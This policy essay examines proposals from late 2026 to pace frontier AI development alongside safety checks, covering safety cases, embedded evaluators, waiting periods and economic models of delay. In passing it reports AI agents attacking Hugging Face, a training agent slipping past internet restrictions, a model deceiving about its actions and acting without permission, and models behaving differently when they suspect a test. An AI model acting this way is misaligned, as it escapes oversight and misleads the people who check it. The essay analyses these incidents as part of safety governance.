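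A safety case is also limited by the evidence that reviewers can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they have to trust the developer on the facts. METR could test more of the facts in its November review because it had access to non-public data.

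### Which claims the evidence supports

The table covers claims that a developer or regulator might want to make about a frontier model in late 2026.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task. | Good | One success is enough if testers check that the model didn't cheat. |
| The model sometimes misbehaves in a certain kind of situation. | Good | Testers or monitors have seen it happen, though in a simulation the model may have suspected a test. |
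| The model misbehaves less than its predecessor in everyday coding. | Fairly good | Both models can attempt the same real tasks, but the tools are simulated. |
| A small program that confines the model meets its specification. | Good, if someone has proved it | The proof depends on the specification and the hardware. |
| The model's time horizon is below a stated limit. | Weak for the strongest models | Long tasks are scarce, and the scoring of cheating can decide the result. |
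| The model cannot do a certain dangerous task. | Weak, unless it fails much easier ones | Better tools or instructions may bring out the ability. |
| Monitoring will catch serious misbehaviour. | Weak to moderate | Obviously destructive actions are easier to catch than subtle ones, and written reasoning has become less informative. |
| The model behaves as well in real use as in tests. | Weak | Models often suspect tests, and the effect on their behaviour varies. |
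| The model has no hidden objective. | None | Inspectors can find an objective but can't show that they haven't missed one. |
| The chance that the model causes a catastrophe in open-ended use is below a stated small number. | None | Nobody has an adequate specification or world model, and tests can't cover the situations that matter most. |

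## The argument that development and verification must proceed together

The evidence about a frontier model's safety is weakest for some of the claims that matter most. People who hold the in-step position want each advance in capability to wait for checks that match it, but not for perfect evidence. Checks here include tests, monitoring and any other method of safety verification. They argue that researchers can't perfect checks far ahead of the systems they need to check, and that checks don't improve by themselves as capability grows. They also consider it unacceptable to run a system beyond some level of capability without adequate checks.

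The argument also depends on an often unstated assumption that each step is small enough for checks developed on one generation of models to work reasonably well on the next. If researchers learn to monitor models that can work alone for a day, their methods will probably be of some use on a model that can work alone for two days, but may be useless on one that can work alone for a year. A developer that goes from a day to a year in a single training run skips the intermediate models on which suitable checks could have been developed.

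### Learning from the models that exist

In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

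Karnofsky made a similar point in 2024 about biological and chemical weapons. To manage that risk, people would like to know which steps of making a weapon a model can help with, and how much it helps each kind of user. He thinks well-grounded answers may not be possible until some models clearly pose the danger, and by then the danger may be significant. Nuclear regulators have an easier task because they estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core.

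Recent experience mostly supports this premise. OpenAI designed its test with planted targets only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning worked less well on Astra than on Sol, so a team that had perfected the method on Sol would have had to redo part of the work.

However, some checks can be ready much earlier. Engineers do not need to know how a model will reason to protect its weights from theft, record who uses it or prove properties of the software that confines it. The premise is strong for checks on behaviour and fairly weak for security and containment.

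The claim that current models are an almost endless source of insight gives only limited support for pacing over a pause. If this is true, researchers could study those models for years while nobody trained anything stronger, so Amodei needs a further reason to keep building. One possible reason is that new models have problems their predecessors lacked, as Astra did, so insights from the old ones eventually stop being enough. A supporter of a pause could answer that this is a good reason not to build the new ones yet.

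### Whether checks would arrive anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to develop some checks. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

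No law made OpenAI do this. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about having finished a job, so the company would lose money by selling one. People who favour advancing first can reasonably expect more decisions of this kind.

Customers have much less reason to care whether a model attacks somebody else, and they can't see what it does inside the company that built it. Checks on those dangers may get worse as capability grows. METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure the best models, and Astra wrote down less of the information its monitors needed.

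Amodei thinks market-like forces can spread good practice. In his November essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and other companies copy it. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

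If this worked well enough, safety practices would spread without any law and the premise would be wrong. Amodei doesn't claim that it works that well. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company and that leading also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that what Anthropic counts as the top is still "woefully inadequate", in which case a race towards it isn't very worthwhile.

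### When running without checks becomes unacceptable

The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but Amodei thinks a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

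He gives no calculation for this estimate in that passage, and the date may well be wrong. Someone who doubts the date can still accept the premise, which requires only that proceeding unchecked becomes too risky at some level of capability. If that level is years away, though, the argument supports developing checks now but gives no reason yet to slow anything down.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on values. In one of Bostrom's examples, an 18.6 per cent chance of killing everyone was worth taking for the sake of people alive today. People who call a risk "unacceptable" may have very different numbers in mind.

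### How pacing differs from its neighbours

The table takes the developer from the invented example, which wants to start training a model in January.

| Approach | What the developer may do in January | What has to happen before it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Train nothing stronger than existing models | A date passes, or governments lift the pause |
| Verification first | Train nothing until researchers have reliable checks for the planned model | Researchers finish the checks in advance |
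| In step | Train up to an agreed checkpoint | The developer passes the checkpoint |
| Differential technological development | Train as planned | Nothing, though governments and companies speed up protective work |

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Slowing the dangerous technology is one way to do this, but it isn't required. For example, a government could pay engineers to repair flaws in hospital software before any AI model can exploit them, without the model's developer changing its schedule.

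Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes them. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. Whether it would notice matters for pacing as well as for a pause, because a company that can't recognise unsafe conditions will also pass checkpoints it should fail.

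### From if-then commitments to safety cases for training

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first well-known policy for developing and verifying AI in step. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the precaution levels biologists use for dangerous germs, and the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Supporters of if-then commitments want them to work this way, with precautions applied before danger is proven.

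Google DeepMind followed in early 2024 with a framework it called exploratory. Karnofsky thought companies were right to publish such rough versions. Some people wanted to delay AI development until risk management matured, and others wanted to delay regulation until then. Karnofsky argued that both groups might have to wait decades, as happened in other industries.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) revised the company's commitments. It classes a model's capability as "High" if the model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. Models with High capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability must also have them during development.

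The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's revised framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this did not increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause. Promising to stop was easiest in 2023, when neither company expected to have to do so soon.

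Both companies nevertheless slowed down later that year. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI used the time to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses, and to extend its monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned run while it trained smaller models and studied how they behaved. This is close to what the in-step argument recommends, because OpenAI let its checks on smaller models determine when the larger run could begin.

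Altman argued in September that the older frameworks had served their purpose but dealt mainly with finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A model can do harm during training, when a pre-release test would come too late to prevent it. That month, one of OpenAI's agents in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot.

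On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for this stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of cases where a model misbehaved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to deploy.

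Altman said earlier in September that OpenAI now wrote explicit safety cases before runs that it expected to increase a model's capabilities substantially. But the guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and say that OpenAI is still working on a framework, so the documents it writes now probably fall short of full safety cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each new level brings surprises of that kind, checks from the previous level may not carry over, which would weaken the assumption about small steps.

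Mowshowitz doesn't know whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks that full implementation would put developers miles ahead of where they are.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei moved towards pacing in stages. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he wanted the US government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He thought more aggressive rules might become necessary later. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on governments to pace development. By September, Amodei had adopted the phrase. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer by helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

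Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In November, he wrote that the evaluators had begun work and that the voluntary White House accord of September had advocated similar steps.

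Embedded evaluators are meant to make the other promises checkable. They would check a company's practices and finished models, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains new models. Assessors who see only a finished model have to infer how it came to behave as it does, but those who watch the training can see whether the developer fixed a fault or only taught the model to hide it, if the records are good enough.

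On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI describes them in detail.

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
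3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. For an initial period of 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

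The fifth principle puts into legal form the argument that development and verification must proceed together. Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute and leaves a qualified agency to set the thresholds, without proposing any values. The fourth principle instead sets a fixed wait, which ends on schedule even if no one has learned enough about the new model. The length of the wait depends on the progress of the checks only because the agency can extend it.

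Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, staff can use the model for safety and security work if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The company has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then.

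To improve that work, Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related jobs, with more than 100 others to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and began training its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. Amodei says no incident caused the delay and presents the measures as experiments. Smaller research projects continue, which makes up for some but far from all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

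### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which absorb some of the particles that keep the chain reaction going. A simple calculation illustrates why the comparison is apt. Suppose capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use. If they can use each model at once, capability grows exponentially at some rate k. If each model has to wait for a time τ first, the growth rate r becomes the solution of

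r = k × e^(−rτ)

Suppose capability doubles every four months with no wait. A 14-day wait stretches the doubling time to about 4.3 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days stretches it to between 5.2 and 5.7 months. If capability would otherwise double every month, the 60 to 90 days stretch the doubling time to between 2.0 and 2.4 months. The longer wait therefore slows growth by roughly a quarter to a third in the slower case and by half or more in the faster one, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent.

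The calculation probably overstates the effect at today's speed because it assumes that all progress comes from models working on their successors. Progress also comes from people's ideas and from companies buying more chips. A developer could also train new models more often, although each would have to wait too.

The wait has to be compared with how fast companies produce models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. At that rate, a company under a 60 to 90 day wait would often finish a newer model before it could use the previous one for research, so its researchers would always be working with models one or two generations old. The delay would give people time to study each new model before it shapes the next, if they use it for that purpose.

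### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They also want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to UA.News, the limit would rise in stages. Before moving to the next level of capability, a company would have to show that it had guarded against that level's risks. It would first have to establish whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

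OpenAI had been moving towards this for months. In September it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported. At the United Nations Security Council that month, Altman said developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring and understanding AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify an initial limit or when it would take effect.

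| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Training or deploying models above set thresholds, and using new models to build their successors | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| What a developer must show | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Protection against the risks of the next level, starting with monitoring |
| How to measure capability | An agency decides | Perplexity, along with other measurements |
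| Who enforces the limit | Regulators with power to block | Not explained |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate it with little compute for any model, including one still in training. It also doesn't run out of difficult tasks the way METR's test did.

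Pachocki acknowledges that different laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One difficulty is that perplexity depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 20, the second has about 7.4. An agreed method could correct for this difference.

Correcting for what perplexity leaves out would be harder. Reinforcement learning and better tools can each make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based mainly on perplexity would restrict pretraining more than the later training that worried OpenAI in August and September. Pachocki's "other measurements" might fill this gap, but they would have to include capability tests like those in Sol's case, where the results depended heavily on scoring.

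Amodei and OpenAI both propose that advances in capability should wait for safety evidence, but they differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give regulators the power to block models. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI has supported a federal framework elsewhere, so this may be an omission from one document rather than a disagreement with Amodei.

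### Preparing thresholds before deciding to slow down

The Institute for Progress (IFP) responded to the employees' letter with a more cautious plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is empirical evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they want the government to prepare now and decide on pacing later.

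Preparation would include specifying thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to other work, such as making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is milder than Amodei's fifth principle, under which regulators could block a model.

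Fist and colleagues set five criteria to limit the harm from being wrong. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

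Their recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, society's resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. On transparency, they recommend that companies voluntarily publish the science of AI progress, as OpenAI did with the design of GPT-3 in 2020. But they want Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research.

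This plan suits someone who accepts that checks won't develop on their own but doubts that AI is close to a dangerous level of capability. Fist and colleagues also favour acting early because they fear that a backlash against AI could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

The plan's weak point is the delay between a company crossing a threshold and the government responding. Fist and colleagues say that automated research could accelerate progress rapidly with little warning. If so, a government that waits until a company crosses the threshold to start debating incentives may be too late. It could avoid most of this delay by deciding in advance what crossing the threshold will automatically trigger, but it would then have already made much of the decision that the plan was meant to postpone. Governments would also need to know that a company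 had crossed the threshold. In November, METR could say only that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds.

### Nobody has specified the standard

Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI all want safety to match capability, yet none has proposed a value for the threshold or said what evidence would be enough to pass it. A critic can fairly say that "in step" could mean almost anything until someone does.

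Karnofsky proposes starting with vague commitments and improving them through use. This has worked to some extent. Anthropic's 2023 policy focused on capability levels, while OpenAI's 2026 guidelines address problems during training that few people were discussing three years earlier. But frequent revision, which he suggested critics should look for, can loosen a standard as well as tighten it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed the commitment that gave the policy most of its force. Outsiders need to see whether a company's revisions loosen or tighten its policy, and whether they come just before a model would have failed the old version.

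A law could move the decision from companies to an agency. The agency would face the same shortage of good tests, but it would not profit from being lenient. Mowshowitz still sees reason to expect trouble, because Anthropic wrote a separate framework alongside its scaling policy to comply with a Californian law. He takes this as proof that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real". The separate framework could also reflect ordinary legal caution, since a company that must obey every sentence of a document will put less into it.

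Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to write the standard itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate over AI rules is public and people are largely wary of the industry. His reply is more convincing for the broad principles than for the thresholds, because only a few specialists, many employed by the developers, will understand how an agency sets those.

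### Promises under competition

The history of scaling policies is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay.

These releases don't prove that the companies broke their word. Pacing means progressing more slowly than they otherwise would have, and nobody can observe how fast that would have been. This also makes the promise nearly impossible for outsiders to test. A promise to leave a certain model out of research for 14 days is much easier to check.

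Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported that President Trump, who rejected calls to slow down, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Trump is right about the prize, a company will find it very hard to keep to its good intentions.

Amodei replies that the rules must be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignores them could endanger everybody. A law would remove the advantage that a careless American company gains over a careful one. It would not bind foreign developers, so Amodei combines his proposals with chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

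### Research that makes models safer and stronger

Pacing is supposed to hold back capability while safety research continues, but some research improves both capability and safety. OpenAI and other laboratories developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want. The same training also helped turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race.

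Both of Amodei's waiting periods exempt safety work, so somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose Anthropic uses a new model on its third day to search for training exercises that other models can pass by cheating. Removing those exercises should make the next model more honest and also more capable, since it will have to learn the skill each exercise was meant to teach. Anthropic is in fact revising its training environments as part of its alignment work.

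Supporters of the in-step argument can accept some of this. They care about the gap between what models can do and what people can check, so they would see research that raises capability a little and improves the checks a lot as a net gain. The exemption becomes a loophole when a company classifies its work by its purpose instead of its likely effects. An embedded evaluator could examine doubtful projects, and a stricter rule could exempt only work that does little for capability, such as protecting the weights.

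### What evaluators may see

A company's claims about pacing are worth little if outsiders can't examine them. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

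Embedded evaluators with access to the schedule and the computer logs could confirm both the delay and the 14-day rule. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still regards the commitment as excellent. An evaluator with partial access may be able to confirm what the company shows them without knowing what is missing.

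Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. Bank supervisors work for a public authority and have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them. Even legal powers may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 outstanding supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023. Its supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

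If a company can choose and pay its own evaluator, a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed framework for a law would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the companies they evaluate and would set up a system to rate and assign evaluators.

### Antitrust law

An agreement between companies to slow down can resemble a cartel, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination that would help pace development are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman replied in September that companies can start earning the public's confidence without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

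Both are probably right, because they have different activities in mind. Any company can write a safety case, admit an auditor or delay its own training without consulting a rival. Companies can often develop technical standards together, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If the companies adopted Pachocki's common limits by private agreement, the arrangement would be closer to a cartel, but a statute like Amodei's fifth principle would mostly avoid that problem.

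## How much delay is worth: models of learning and safety research

Every form of pacing causes delay, and economists have built models of when that delay is worth it. A simple hypothetical example illustrates most of their logic.

Suppose a company has a new technology that is dangerous with probability p = 0.1. If it is safe, it yields a benefit b = 10 a year for ten years, until something better replaces it. If it is dangerous, launching it causes a loss L = 300. The expected value of launching now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

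Suppose the company tests for a year instead. The replacement still arrives on the same date, so a safe technology yields only nine years of benefit, which contributes 0.9 × 90 = 81. The test catches a share d of dangerous cases, and the company cancels those without loss. It launches the rest, at an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − d) × 300, or 30 − 30d. The expected value of waiting is therefore 81 − (30 − 30d), or 51 + 30d.

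If the test catches nothing, waiting is worth 51, which is 9 less than launching now. Waiting wins only if 30d is more than 9, so the test has to catch over 30 per cent of dangerous cases. In general, a year's delay gives up (1 − p)b and avoids a loss of pdL, so waiting wins if

d > (1 − p)b / (pL).

Real tests also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe cases, the benefit after waiting falls from 81 to 72.9, and waiting is worth 42.9 + 30d. The test then has to catch more than 57 per cent of dangerous cases to justify waiting. The required detection rate nearly doubles because each false alarm loses nine years of benefit, while the delay loses only one.

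The value of waiting a year therefore depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose 99 per cent of safe models pass. If unsafe models pass 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 77. If unsafe models can detect that they are being tested and pass 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 53, which is less than the company would get by launching at once.

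Testing also has diminishing returns. If each year of testing catches half of the remaining dangers, waiting one year is worth 66 and waiting two years is worth 64.5.

People who agree on how well a test works can still disagree about whether it justifies a year's delay if they estimate the risk differently. At a 20 per cent risk, a test that catches one dangerous case in seven justifies the delay, but at 2 per cent even a perfect test doesn't.

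Someone who fears extinction might set L very high, at 30,000 for example. Waiting is then better than launching now even if the test catches only one dangerous case in 300, but launching after the test is better than abandoning the technology only if the test catches more than 97 per cent of dangerous cases.

### Learning by waiting and learning by building

The example depends on the assumption that a year of waiting produces evidence. Economists who model AI regulation make different assumptions about where evidence comes from, so their advice differs.

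*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) points out that this learning is public and doesn't depend on what regulators or firms decide. Going slowly sacrifices some benefits but doesn't reduce what society learns, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, with adoption speeding up later. Unregulated firms adopt it inefficiently because they don't bear all the damage. A uniform rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors, could give the best results in the model.

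According to the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth in a technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. The invented example shows one way this can happen. With a flat benefit, the first year accounts for a tenth of the ten-year total. If the benefit doubled every year, the first year would account for only about a thousandth, so waiting a year would give up little of the benefit, and most of the danger would also come later. If the possible damage were still three times the total benefit, a test would need to catch only 0.3 per cent of dangerous cases to justify the wait.

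Gans (2024) considers the case where people discover AI's harms by using it, so they learn nothing by waiting. The best policy is then generally to adopt AI faster, so that harms surface sooner and people can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible.

To see why reversal matters, suppose that a dangerous technology in the invented example does 30 in damage each year, and that one year of use reveals the danger. If the company can then withdraw it, launching now is worth 90 − 3, or 87, which is more than the 81 it would get by waiting a year for a perfect test. If the company can't withdraw it, launching now is worth 60, as before.

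In 2023, the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also modelled learning through use. They found that requiring approval or testing would not be enough by itself, but that if testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with developer liability comes close to the best outcome. Their advice is compatible with both regulation and learning by doing, because a trial on a limited group of users is itself a way to learn from use.

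Gans also notes that uncertainty about the rules can discourage innovation. He cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. A regulator who delays a technology to learn about it may therefore want to announce in advance what would end the delay.

Neither assumption fits frontier AI completely. Researchers can learn a good deal from existing AI systems, but some problems appear only in new ones. These models of learning also concern adoption, meaning how widely firms use a technology, while most pacing proposals concern how capable a developer makes its next model. Gans's argument is a good reason to let hospitals and law firms try today's AI systems, but a weaker reason to train much stronger ones, especially if a dangerous model could do irreversible harm before anyone withdrew it.

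### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In their 2026 paper on technology speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both by waiting and by scaling up. They ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know how a firm learns or exactly what the firm wants. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as the regulator receives new evidence.

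Their proof depends on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and the firm can't scale it back down.
- If it is good, society gains more the further the firm scales it. If it is bad, society loses more.
- The firm is at least as willing to gamble as society, because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm keeps a large share of the gains.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.

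The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. It then bars the firm from going beyond that path and charges nothing for staying within it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or caps gives society a better result in the worst case.

The reasoning has two parts. First, the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no scheme can do better than having the regulator steer the technology directly, so that is the most any scheme can guarantee. Second, a firm that goes slower than the limit does society no harm. Suppose the firm gains 100 if the technology is good and loses 50 if it is bad, while society gains 100 or loses 300. The firm wants to go ahead unless it thinks the chance of a bad technology is above two thirds, while society would want to stop at one quarter. So if even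 the firm wants to stop, the regulator would agree.

The firm's willingness to continue is much less informative. A firm that puts the danger at 50 per cent will continue, although society expects to lose 100. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this kind of belief "weak optimism" and show why many taxes fail when a firm holds it. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing for a while. After that, each further period without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. Society's losses can then grow without limit. A tax could prevent this if the regulator knew how the firm learned and what it stood to gain, but a hard cap works without that knowledge.

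Another advantage of an adaptive speed limit is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway, so a firm can't gain by racing ahead and betting that the regulator will give in. If the technology has a finite number of levels, no other scheme with the best worst-case guarantee has this property. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the result to cases where safety research or new institutions can turn a bad technology into a good one over time.

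This is a strong argument for the form of a rule, but it leaves open how strict the rule should be. A regulator who is almost sure that the technology is bad would set the limit at zero, which amounts to a ban. A very optimistic regulator might set it so high that it never slows anyone down. People who want to regulate first and people who want to advance first could therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about where to set the limit. Even the best available worst case might be quite bad, and a regulator who knew more about the firm might do better with another scheme.

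The theorem also applies only to a single firm with no foreign rival. It requires the regulator to measure how far the firm has scaled, which METR could not do reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence, which would rise in stages, has roughly the form they recommend.

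### Four ways to pace a frontier company

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests several such limits. The project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to reduce the chance that AI systems permanently take control from people.

| Option | Example | What auditors must check | A difficulty the group raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to running models for outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
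| Compute floors | At least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | How the company divides its compute and what it publishes | Companies may keep their best code out of research they have to publish |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models do AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
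| Risk threshold | Each company may incur less than 1 per cent existential risk a month | The risk itself | Assessors' judgements are subjective and open to pressure |

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk threshold, with either the floors or the lag as an intermediate step. The nine-month lag is a longer version of the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes.

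The publication rule in the compute floors cleverly avoids the problem of telling safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to make models stronger would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules were working.

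The group prefers the risk threshold in principle because the other options control speed, which is only a proxy for danger. Under a threshold, a company could keep advancing if it switched to a safer but less efficient design. Fixed compute shares also provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group thinks time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. But it concedes that a government could abuse a judgement-based system to punish a company it disliked.

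The group's members disagree about when aggressive pacing should start. They are confident it would be good from about when AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good today, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good.

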